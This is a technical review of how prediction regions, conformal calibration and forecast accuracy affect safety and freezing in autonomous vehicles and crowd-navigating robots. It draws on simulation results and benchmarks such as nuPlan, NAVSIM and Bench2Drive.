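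Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also weakens pass-or-fail tests. If the planner requires an estimated distance of 2 metres, each of these paths has a 16% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 97%. The effect is smaller if some paths really are better than others, or if the estimates share their errors, as they do when the planner tests every path against the same simulated futures.

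Some planners that estimate collision risk from samples have underestimated it. *RAP* (2022) describes a robot that estimates its risk from sampled pedestrian paths. With few samples, it underestimated the risk and kept too closely to its preferred course. *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (2020) reports that an older sampling-based optimiser often significantly underestimated the collision risk.

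Giving each plan its own conformal prediction region doesn't remove the problem. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* points out that coverage for each action separately doesn't guarantee coverage for the action the planner chooses. Suppose there are 20 plans, and in every drive exactly one plan's region is too small. If this happens to each plan equally often, every region has 95% coverage. But a region that is too small makes its plan look safe, so the planner may choose the plan with the faulty region in every drive and have 0% coverage.

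A forecast-then-plan system avoids this because it draws one set of regions around the agents before it chooses a plan. If all the agents stay inside their regions, every plan that keeps the required distance from the regions is safe. The chance that the chosen plan comes too close to an agent is therefore at most the chance that some agent leaves its region, however many plans the planner compared. This advantage of separating the two modules depends on the assumption that agents move the same way whatever the car does.

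A system with a region for each plan can also account for the selection by dividing the allowed failure rate among the plans. With 20 plans and a total failure rate of 5%, each plan can get 0.25%, which makes every region larger. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. The method tries the strictest limits first, then looser ones, and stops before a candidate exceeds the allowed risk, with a correction for limited data. The paper tests it on tasks such as answering medical questions and designing molecules, so its value for driving is unknown.

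Separating forecasting from planning doesn't prevent every selection effect. If engineers try 20 predictors on the same calibration data and keep the one with the smallest circles, those circles will tend to be too small, so the engineers need fresh data to calibrate the winner. The car also selects when to go. Suppose it waits at a junction until the regions leave a gap, which happens in 20% of drives. The 5% of drives in which someone leaves their region could all be among them. The guarantee would still hold over all drives, but someone would be outside their region in 25% of the drives in which the car went.

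## What goes wrong when other people react to the vehicle?

People at a kerb watch how a car approaches before they decide to cross. A forecast-then-plan car chooses its approach partly by the size of the prediction regions for those people. Engineers size the regions from recordings of how people moved around earlier cars. The plan therefore depends on the regions, which depend on how people behave, which in turn depends on the plan.

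Suppose engineers record pedestrians around cars that hold their speed. The predictor forecasts that everyone waits. That is right to within 1 metre in 95% of the recordings, so each prediction region is a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The planner adds a safety distance of 1.5 metres, so the car has to stay 2.5 metres from every forecast position. The lane leaves room for only 2 metres, so the car slows down at every kerb, and pedestrians who see a car slow down are more likely to step out. If 15% of them now cross instead of 5%, the circles contain people only 85% of the time. The engineers can recalibrate on new recordings, but the new circles have to be larger to contain many of the people who cross. The car then slows down even more, and people's behaviour changes again.

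The first condition of Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee is that the car does not affect how people move, which rules out this feedback. If that condition fails, so does the condition on the calibration data, because the people in the recordings were reacting to a car that drove differently. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Data about her are not exchangeable with data from a situation in which the car accelerates.

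A new plan can invalidate the calibration even if nobody reacts to it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used recordings of a robot arm that picks up, pushes and folds objects. A neural network predicts what the arm's camera will show after each movement, and its errors tend to be larger for larger movements. Mittal and Gupta calibrated regions for 90% coverage on a sample that favoured small movements, then tested them on a sample that favoured large ones, as if a new planner had started making larger movements. Coverage fell to 55.0%, although the arm and the network were the same. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new movements raised coverage to 90.9%.

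Reweighting works for the arm because its response to a given movement stays the same. It might help a car if the recordings include what each car did, and if some of those cars drove the way the new planner does. But if nobody recorded a car slowing early at a kerb, there are no such cases to give more weight. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, from 500 calibration cases to about 73 in the hardest test.

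### Regions that are too small

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car that drives past a pedestrian who reacts to it. If we read the simulation's units as metres and seconds, a run lasts five seconds and the pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second. The car also pushes her away from it at a speed of

1 / (1 + s²),

where *s* is the distance between them. At 3 metres the push is 0.1 metres per second, and at 1 metre it is 0.5. The researchers deliberately gave the car a predictor that ignores the push and forecasts that she will walk straight on. The car had to stay 0.8 metres from her, and the target coverage was 90%. In each round, the car carried out its plan 1,000 times, which produced 1,000 new trajectories of the pedestrian.

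Two of the methods compared measured the forecast errors only once, one of them with pedestrians who did not react to the car. Both had a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero, meaning that the pedestrian left her region at some point in almost every run. Another method measured the errors again in every round and used the result directly as the next radius. Its coverage also dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds, but recovered once the radius stopped changing. The researchers' own method adds a correction. Its radius started large and shrank to about 0.78, and its coverage stayed at the 90% target.

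A smaller circle lets the car drive closer, and a closer car pushes the pedestrian further from her forecast position. With a radius of 0.54 metres, the car may pass 1.34 metres from that position, where the push is 0.36 metres per second. With a radius of 0.78 metres, it must stay 1.58 metres away, where the push is 0.29 metres per second. The methods with smaller circles had lower planning costs, so engineers who looked only at the car's performance would have preferred them.

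Low coverage doesn't mean that the car hit anyone, because in this simulation the car pushes the pedestrian away. She tends to leave the region on the side far from the car, and the distance between them grows.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' second experiment shows the difference between coverage and collision avoidance more clearly. They simulated a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flying among five others, and every method avoided all collisions. They attribute this to the drones having been trained together to avoid collisions, so that changing one drone's margin hardly affected how the others flew. The correction still improved performance. It reduced the radius from 8 metres to about 1 metre, while the methods that calibrated once stayed at about 1.31 metres and made less progress towards their goals.

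The two experiments are good evidence that reactions can invalidate the coverage figure, but they provide little evidence about how often this leads to a collision, because the simulated pedestrian only ever moves away from the car. A real pedestrian may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, and she would then leave her predicted region on the side where the car is about to pass.

### How the correction works

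The correction limits how much the car's behaviour can change from one round to the next. It relies on a feedback strength *κ*, which is how far a change in the car's commands can shift a person's path, multiplied by how much the commands change when the radius changes. If *κ* is 0.3, changing the radius by 1 metre can shift anyone's path, and therefore increase the forecast error, by at most 0.3 metres.

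Each round has four steps:

1. Drive the current plan many times and record how people move.
2. Compute the radius *q* that conformal prediction gives for these recordings.
3. Choose the smallest new radius that satisfies

   r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.
4. Plan with the new radius, and go back to step 1.

The last term in the inequality allows for people's reaction to the new plan. The new radius appears on both sides because it determines the plan that people will react to. If *q* is no larger than the old radius, the solution is

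r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the measured radius is 0.8 and the feedback strength is 0.3. If the planner switched straight to 0.8, the radius would drop by 1.2 metres and the errors could grow by 0.36, to 1.16, so the new circle would be too small. The formula gives a radius of (0.8 + 0.6) / 1.3, or about 1.08 metres. This is a drop of 0.92, so the errors can grow by at most 0.28, to 1.08 metres, which matches the new radius. If all later measurements give 0.78, the next three radii are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78.

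If the measured radius is larger than the old one, the formula becomes

r_new = (q − κ × r_old) / (1 − κ).

With an old radius of 0.8 and a measured radius of 1.0, this gives a new radius of 1.09. The new radius is larger than the measured one because enlarging the circle also changes the plan, and people may react to that change too.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, for every round, with 95% confidence over that round's recordings, the regions in the next round have at least 90% coverage. Because the recorded errors might happen to be unusually small, they take the 939th smallest of the 1,000 errors rather than the 901st, as the ordinary rule would. The guarantee also requires the planner to find a path that respects the new regions.

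### What the correction needs

The guarantee requires a known upper bound on how strongly people react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive one by assuming that a small change in the car's motion causes only a limited change in a person's next step, and then adding up the effects over the run. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a deviation can grow by 10% per step, the sum multiplies the reaction by about 1,160 after 50 steps and 138,000 after 100. They acknowledge that the bound can be much too cautious even for moderate horizons, and suggest estimating the reaction from simulated or recorded runs. That estimate can be wrong, so the guarantee becomes somewhat less certain.

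The assumption suits a pedestrian who drifts a little further when the car comes a little closer, but it is less suitable for one who decides between waiting and crossing. If a pedestrian crosses when the car slows to below 8 metres per second and otherwise waits, two plans that differ by only 0.1 metres per second can lead to positions 4 metres apart three seconds later. A bound that covers this reaction would have to allow 40 metres of movement for every metre per second of difference in speed, so *κ* would be very large.

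The formula for a growing radius works only if *κ* is below 1. At 1 or above, each metre added to the circle may cause people to stray by another metre or more, so no larger radius is certain to be enough. The proof that the radius settles near a fixed value requires *κ* to be below 1/3. In the proof, the distance from that value can be multiplied in each round by up to

2κ / (1 − κ),

plus an error from the limited number of recordings. For a *κ* of 0.3 this factor is 0.86, so the distance shrinks. At 1/3 it is exactly 1. The quadcopter experiment used 0.6, for which it is 3, so the convergence proof does not apply, even though the radius did settle. The coverage guarantee for each round can still hold at 0.6 if that figure really is an upper bound.

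The method must also start with a radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the vehicle might use, such as the 8 metres in the drone experiment. On a city street, a car that had to stay 8 metres from every forecast position would hardly move. The engineers also need many runs of the same situation under the same plan, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real street.

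### Later work on the correction

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, applies the correction to errors in a vehicle's model of its own motion. It begins with a small mathematical example in which a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The controller must keep a number above zero, but its model has the effect of its commands backwards, so a command meant to raise the number lowers it. During calibration the commands happen to raise the number, and the system is always safe. The engineers then measure the model's error and add it as a margin. The controller now issues stronger commands to stay away from zero, and these push the number below zero in every run.

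The maze test had 17 round obstacles and a 90% coverage target. The margin held in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration but no correction, and 99.8% with both. All three versions avoided every collision, so, as is usual, coverage below the target did not necessarily lead to collisions.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots. In one simulation, ground robots and drones travelled in formation around obstacles, and each robot allowed for errors in its predicted acceleration. Without the correction, coverage fell below the 90% target and fewer robots stayed collision-free after the first update. Robots that kept the margins from the first calibration did substantially worse. The prediction errors concerned the robots' own motion, so the experiment is only indirect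 evidence about pedestrians.

The formation task used feedback strengths of 9.4 for ground robots and 10.3 for drones. With a strength of 9.4, a single radius could move only about a tenth of the way towards a smaller measured value in each round. The radius in the example above would shrink from 2 metres to 1.88 instead of 1.08. Strong reactions therefore slow the correction and keep the vehicle cautious for longer. If the method finds no valid new margins, it goes back to the cautious ones it started with.

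### One method, two opposite errors

Calibrating once can also make regions too large. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated small vehicles that started at different points on a circle and had to reach goals on roughly the opposite side. Each vehicle predicted the others' motion and planned around it. With two vehicles, only one used prediction regions, and up to 15% of positions were allowed to fall outside them. With three vehicles, all of them used regions, and the limit was 10%.

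| Vehicles | Regions | Positions outside regions | Collisions | Reached goal without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
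| Three | Recalibrated in rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the regions from a single calibration were much too large. The vehicle that used them never collided, but in 9.5% of runs it failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds. In some of these runs, the two vehicles blocked each other. With three vehicles, the same procedure made the regions much too small, and they missed four times as many positions as allowed. Even so, only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision.

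The vehicles' paths suggest why the errors went in opposite directions. When one of two vehicles began to use regions, the other strayed less from its direct path (0.08 instead of 0.12), probably because the cautious vehicle was already making way. This made the other vehicle easier to predict, so the old circles were larger than necessary. When all three vehicles used regions, they strayed about three times as far as before (0.72 instead of 0.23), which made them harder to predict and left the old circles too small. So even if engineers know that people will react to the car, they can't assume that adding a margin to the old circles is the right fix.

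Binny and Dixit also recalibrate in rounds, but instead of adding a correction for the next round's reaction, they move the radius only part of the way to each new measurement. Their guarantee applies once the regions have stopped changing, which they prove will happen if the feedback is weak enough. With three vehicles, the regions began to change again in further rounds without retraining the predictor. Retraining it in each round gave the highest success rate with both two and three vehicles.

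### The freezing robot

If the regions a robot must avoid are too large, it may find no path at all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a person would usually get through.

To pass between two people, a robot must keep the safety distance *ε* plus the radius *C* from both of their forecast positions. If the people are a distance *D* apart, this is possible only if

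2 × (ε + C) ≤ D.

If two people stand 3 metres apart and the safety distance is 0.5 metres, the gap between them closes when the forecast-error radius around each person reaches 1 metre. Forecast errors easily grow that large. The car in the earlier examples had a radius of 1.8 metres at three seconds, so it would find no path between the two people.

Trautman and Krause argued that a better predictor with smaller regions would not solve this problem, even if it forecast each person perfectly. In a crowd with 0.8 people per square metre, neighbours are about 1.1 metres apart on average. Even if the regions have a radius of zero, a safety distance of 0.5 metres on each side leaves a strip 12 centimetres wide. At one person per square metre, nothing is left. People still walk through such crowds because others turn a shoulder or step aside for them. Trautman and Krause called this joint collision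 avoidance, and concluded that a robot has to expect people to make room.

Their argument depends on what counts as a "perfect" forecast. If two people walk side by side towards a robot, a forecast of where each would go without the robot shows no gap between them. But they may separate if the robot moves forward, or walk around it if it stops. The predictor therefore has no single true future to learn until the robot has chosen its plan. A smaller radius helps only when there is already a gap that people would leave open whatever the robot does.

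The team later tested this in 488 runs of a robot in a busy university cafeteria, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015). A planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. The team was testing its own cooperative planner, on a slow robot among people who had time to step aside, so the results don't show that a car could rely on people in the same way. A later section covers the risks of models that forecast such reactions.

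### Getting unstuck without a model of cooperation

Replanning solves part of the problem, because the regions shrink as the steps they cover come closer. With the earlier radii of 1.8 metres at three seconds and 0.36 metres at one second, the gap between the two people looks closed from three seconds away and open from one second away. A robot moving at 1 metre per second can approach, ready to stop, and go through once the gap looks open. A car at 13 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop, so it can't wait until it is one second away to find out. Du Toit and Burdick's planner plans for this shrinkage by allowing for what the robot will observe later.

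A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to get stuck. *Frozone* (2020), by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, predicts where nearby pedestrians will go, marks the area in which the robot would probably freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it. They report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. The method works without predicting that people will make room, but the robot needs another route, and a car that has to merge or a robot that has to get through a crowded doorway may not have one.

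Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test also supports these replies to some extent. After recalibration shrank the regions, the share of runs in which the vehicle neither reached the goal nor collided fell from 9.5% to 3%, even though the planner still had no forecast of how the other vehicle would respond to its plan. Much of the freezing therefore came from oversized regions. But two vehicles in an open space always have a way around each other. Trautman and Krause's argument is about crowds in which the gaps between people are too small even with perfect forecasts, and neither replanning nor smaller regions would widen those gaps.

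### When stopping is the hazard

The 95% guarantee doesn't require the car to get anywhere, so freezing doesn't count as a failure, and a planner could meet the target by never moving the car. Binny and Dixit's success rate is a better measure here because it counts a run as a success only if the vehicle reaches its goal in time and without a collision.

Stopping can also cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 13 metres per second finds no valid path and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Another car is following 13 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver also brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the second car hits the first at nearly 9 metres per second (32 km/h). If the first car had braked at only 2 metres per second squared, the same response from the second driver would have avoided the crash. Regions that suddenly grow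 are especially dangerous because they can turn a gentle slowdown into an emergency stop.

A stopped car can still put others at risk. Drivers behind it may pull into the oncoming lane to get past. If it stops across a junction, it can block an ambulance, and if it stops beside a crossing, it can hide a pedestrian from drivers who overtake it.

Over-caution can also reinforce itself. If people learn that a car always stops for them, more of them will step out in front of it, and each recalibration will then make the car stop more often.

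## Do more accurate forecasts make driving safer?

A more accurate predictor seems likely to prevent many of the failures described so far. Smaller errors would let engineers draw smaller regions, so the car would freeze less often without coming closer to anyone. Research groups already compete to reduce the distance between forecast and recorded paths, and their results now differ little. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on the leaderboard for Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. On Waymo's leaderboard, 8 centimetres separates the top 20.

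The direct way to test whether those centimetres matter is to run the same planner with different predictors and compare how the car drives.

### Fifty scenes

Bouzidi and colleagues did this with two planners. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so they used the 50 conflict scenes mentioned earlier, each with 15 seconds of replayed traffic. At some moment in each scene, the ego vehicle and another road user had to be on course to arrive within three seconds of each other at the point where their paths met. For example, a scene would qualify if a car was 30 metres from that point at 10 metres per second and a cyclist was 10 metres from it at 5 metres per second, because they would arrive one second apart.

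One planner used only the most probable mode, while the other, a contingency planner, prepared for several modes at once. Three of the predictors, MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, are neural networks, and each also had a "mini" version with fewer parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The simplest predictor used motion rules, either constant velocity or six variations on it, such as braking or turning slightly.

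| Predictor | Parameters, millions | Forecast error, metres | Collisions, one mode | Score, one mode | Collisions, contingency | Score, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
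| Autobot | 1.5 | 1.07 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Motion rules | – | 2.93 (one path), 1.52 (six) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The forecast error is that of the closest forecast path during the simulated drives, and the nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1.

With the one-mode planner, perfect forecasts and MTR's forecasts each led to a collision in six of the 50 scenes. Wayformer-Mini, whose forecasts were off by almost 0.9 metres, led to five. Most of these collisions therefore seem to come from the planner. It weighs distance from forecast positions against progress along the route, so it may choose a path that comes too close to other road users even when the forecasts are perfect.

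With the contingency planner, the car collided in one scene when it used the oracle's forecasts, four when it used MTR's, and one when it used those of MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR. The three-scene gap between MTR and MTR-Mini doesn't show that the smaller network is safer, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two were equally safe. The experiment found no benefit from MTR's extra 56 million parameters.

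The evidence for a difference between the planners is stronger. Over all eight predictors, the one-mode planner collided in 55 of 400 runs and the contingency planner in 19, and the contingency planner did better with every predictor. The 400 runs reuse the same 50 scenes, so they are weaker evidence than 400 separate scenes would be. The contingency planner also drove more slowly, which may account for part of its advantage. With the oracle, it averaged 8.6 metres per second and the one-mode planner averaged 9.2.

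Accuracy still mattered when errors were large. The contingency planner's score stayed fairly steady until the average forecast error in a scene reached about 1.3 metres, then dropped. All six neural networks had average errors below that level, so the experiment mostly compared predictors that were already accurate enough for this planner. The motion rules were not accurate enough, and their score was clearly lower. But they led to only two collisions, half as many as MTR, so the lower score must reflect something other than collisions.

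### Forecasts that keep still

Bouzidi and colleagues also measured how much a forecast changes from one cycle to the next. At each cycle, they took the furthest point of the forecast and compared it with the place where the next cycle's forecast put the same agent at the same moment. They then divided the distance by the agent's current speed:

instability = ‖x̂(now) − x̂(next cycle)‖ / v.

Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second. If one forecast shows him turning left, the next shows him going straight, and their end points are 10 metres apart, the instability is 2. Lower is better, and the oracle scores 0. The motion rules scored about 1, MTR and Wayformer between 2.6 and 3.2, and the two Autobots 5.5 and 6.1.

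The one-mode planner drove worst with the Autobots forecasts. It scored 0.697 with both the motion rules and MTR, although the motion rules' forecasts were far less accurate. The stability of those forecasts may have made up for their errors. The contingency planner was much less sensitive to instability, probably because it had already prepared for both modes, so a change in which one was more likely mattered less.

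This suggests that stability helps, but the Autobots were also the least accurate networks during the drives and less confident about which mode was right. With only two unstable predictors, both from the same family, the experiment can't separate these causes. Stability is also a poor goal by itself, because it favours a predictor that always forecasts that a pedestrian will wait over one that correctly changes its forecast as soon as the pedestrian steps out.

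*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids the second problem. It applies to forecasts of how two road users will pass each other. A forecast counts as consistent if the most likely outcome changes at most once during the encounter, so the predictor can correct a mistake but not switch back and forth.

Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast stability and driving performance, possibly because of the planners they used. One samples many possible futures and the other relies mainly on short-term forecasts, so a jump in a single predicted path several seconds ahead should have little effect on either.

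### Perfect forecasts and no forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues tested a wider range. They gave five planners three kinds of forecast: the planner's usual one, a perfect one, and none at all, which meant replacing every forecast position with zeros. They used 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes from nuPlan and 80 harder ones, with jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way, and lane changes in dense traffic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. These are the results for three of the planners:

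| Planner | Forecast | Ordinary scenes, replayed traffic | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Harder scenes, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.84 | 92.28 | 41.88 |
| PDM-Closed | Perfect | 93.80 | – | – |
| PDM-Closed | None | 41.07 | 40.33 | 30.63 |
| DTPP | Its own | 64.54 | 68.23 | 37.27 |
| DTPP | Perfect | 53.65 | 64.04 | 25.12 |
| DTPP | None | 51.09 | 54.81 | 21.72 |
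| DIPP | Its own | 73.35 | 77.65 | 21.25 |
| DIPP | Perfect | 74.19 | 79.02 | 12.90 |
| DIPP | None | 49.58 | 56.86 | 13.07 |

PDM-Closed is the forecast-then-plan system in this comparison. Instead of a learned predictor, it uses the assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. Forecasts are clearly necessary, but in ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, this crude one captured 98% of the benefit of a perfect forecast over none.

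More accurate forecasts might have helped more in the harder scenes, but there is no result for PDM-Closed with perfect forecasts there. As with the crowds in the last section, the true future of people who react to the car depends on the plan it chooses.

DTPP, a joint planner, did worse with perfect forecasts than with its own in all three columns. In one scene, it hit a crossing pedestrian when given her true path but avoided her when using its own inaccurate forecast. This may be because DTPP learned to score its plans using its own forecasts, so exact forecasts differ from what it was trained on. Distelzweig and colleagues mention the learned scoring as a possible weakness but deliberately don't blame any one planner's design.

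The overall score can also obscure changes in safety. On the harder scenes, perfect forecasts significantly improved DTPP's collision and time-to-collision scores, but its overall score fell from 37 to 25, so it must have lost points on other measures. With perfect forecasts, DIPP's overall score rose slightly in ordinary scenes, but its collision scores got worse on the harder ones.

If forecasts weren't the bottleneck, the narrow range of candidate plans may have been. PDM-Closed chooses from 15 plans, which combine five speeds with three sideways positions in its own lane. When Distelzweig and colleagues added plans that move into neighbouring lanes, for a total of 60, the score on the harder scenes rose from 41.88 to 63.66. With 60 plans all in its own lane, the score was only 42.96. A car stuck behind a parked van needs a plan that goes around it, which a forecast can't supply. However,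 the score for these scenes includes credit for lane changes, so part of the gain comes from reaching the right lane rather than from avoiding collisions.

### A forecast inside a network

A different kind of experiment suggests that planners do use their forecasts. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied neural networks that have no separate predictor. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify from a network's internal activity where it predicts another vehicle will be and where it plans to go. They then changed that activity to shift the vehicle's predicted position and checked whether the network's plan changed.

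The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network that imitates human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a third, which forecasts the motion of several vehicles together. In most of these cases, the researchers had planted a false forecast that put the other vehicle in the car's way, to see if the plan would avoid that vehicle. They corrected a real mistake in only 34 cases across the three networks. These corrections often restored a sensible plan, but the researchers read the plan from inside the network and did not have the car drive it.

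Jeon and colleagues also found that, before simulated collisions, the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second. This kind of mistake would hardly change an average over ordinary traffic, because the network forecasts most vehicles well most of the time. The plan also sometimes stayed close to the right path even when the forecast was wrong, which fits the results for PDM-Closed.

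Together, these experiments suggest that a planner needs accurate forecasts for only a few agents at a few moments, and that extra accuracy elsewhere helps little. The standard distance scores, however, average over all agents and moments.

### Honest uncertainty

A forecast also includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, and for a planner that uses this estimate, its accuracy may matter more than low prediction error. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* with a simulated robot that had to cross crowds of recorded pedestrians in 268 scenarios. They kept the same planner, a form of model predictive control (MPC), and trained each of four predictors twice, once in the usual way and once with an objective that also rewards accurate coverage.

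The comparison covered 16 pairs across four sets of scenarios. With the new training, the collision rate fell in ten pairs, rose in five and stayed the same in one. In six of the ten pairs with fewer collisions, the average distance error increased. The most extreme case was the predictor DSTIGCN on the ETH recordings. Its distance error almost tripled, from 1.14 metres to 3.25, while the average gap between stated and actual coverage fell from 16 percentage points to 6. The collision rate fell from 20% to 9%.

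In that case, however, the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal and followed a path 30% longer, because larger regions made it take detours. Better coverage also did not always reduce collisions. On the HOTEL recordings, coverage improved for all four predictors, but collisions rose for three of them, by one to three in 64 scenarios. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues suggest that small improvements in coverage are not enough to affect the planner. With so few collisions, chance is an equally good explanation.

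### Recorded traffic and live traffic

Researchers had already noticed that forecast accuracy doesn't match driving quality well. In 2023, Tran and colleagues tried to find out why by testing eight predictors and two planners in a simulator where traffic reacts to the car, with 50 scenarios for each predictor. They also tested the predictors on recordings from the same simulator, so that differences between simulated and real roads could not explain any mismatch.

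Prediction error on the recordings had almost no relation to driving performance with the simpler planner. With the more sophisticated one, larger errors tended to go with better driving. When the researchers measured the error again during the live drives, smaller errors went with better driving for both planners.

They call the cause the dynamics gap. In a live drive, the forecast, the plan and other people's behaviour affect one another, as the last section described. A recording lacks this feedback because the car in it follows the same path whichever predictor the engineers are testing.

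Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to the dynamics gap with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the other. These percentages measure how far the correlation between forecast error and driving performance moved towards a perfect −1 when the team switched to live errors. Their figures imply that it went from about 0 to −0.77 for the simpler planner and from about 0.65 to −0.51 for the other. Scoring the closest of several forecast paths instead of a single path would account for another 70% with the simpler planner, so the two effects overlap and the percentages are not shares of a whole.

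Live forecast errors also depend on how the car drives. A smooth, predictable car probably makes the people around it easier to forecast, as the cautious vehicle did in Binny and Dixit's simulations. Good driving may therefore reduce forecast error as much as accurate forecasts improve driving. The performance measure averaged safety, speed and smoothness, and it defined safety as staying at least 1 metre from others because one planner almost never collided.

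### Training on one's own mistakes

If the problem is that predictors learn from recordings in which someone else was driving, engineers can train them on the consequences of their own forecasts. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, do this for forecasts of the ego vehicle's own motion:

1. The network forecasts the car's path for the next six seconds.
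2. A simulator moves the car along the first two seconds of that path, while some of the surrounding vehicles react to it and others replay their recordings.
3. The network forecasts again from wherever the car has ended up.
4. Training penalises the distance between each new forecast and the path that the recorded driver took, so the network learns to steer back after a small mistake.

With one six-second forecast and no replanning, ordinary training and this closed-loop training had similar collision rates of 2.98% and 2.91% on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving. When the car replanned every second, closed-loop training reduced the rate by 27%, from 2.74% to 2.00%. At a busy intersection in Frankfurt, the reduction was 79.5%, from 10.13% to 2.08%. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports the same pattern on three datasets. Closed-loop training made no difference to a single forecast,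 but at the highest replanning rate it reduced collisions by 22%, 35% and 17%.

On nuScenes, Yadav and Meisen found that ordinary and closed-loop training gave the same average distance from the recorded path at every replanning rate. A distance score would have rated the two networks as equal, although one collided about a quarter less often when it replanned every second. At the intersection, the ordinary network's collision rate rose from 1.43% with a single plan to 14.04% when it replanned every half second, while the closed-loop network's rate rose from 1.31% to 5.81%. Engineers who rely on replanning to correct forecasting mistakes should therefore check that their predictor can cope with the situations that replanning creates.

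These results are only indirect evidence about forecast-then-plan systems. The network forecasts the car's own path and the simulator drives the car along it, so the network does the planner's job. The test also replayed recorded traffic. Recorded drivers left room for the recorded car, so a car that stays close to the recorded path is usually safe, but one that strays can hit vehicles that would have braked for it on a real road. The replay may therefore exaggerate the danger of replanning.

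### Do open-loop scores put systems in the right order?

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computing, so engineers would like an open-loop score that ranks systems in the same order. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for complete driving systems and compared the systems' order in open-loop tests with their order on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

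Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but one of this size could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, matched closed-loop results much better. It places a four-second plan in recorded traffic and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and a few other measures. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. An open-loop test can therefore be informative if it measures what would happen if the car followed the plan. But these tests evaluate the car's plans, so they don't show whether a similar test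 would rank predictors correctly.

The collision part of NAVSIM's score had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight systems avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of cases, so their collision scores differed little. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

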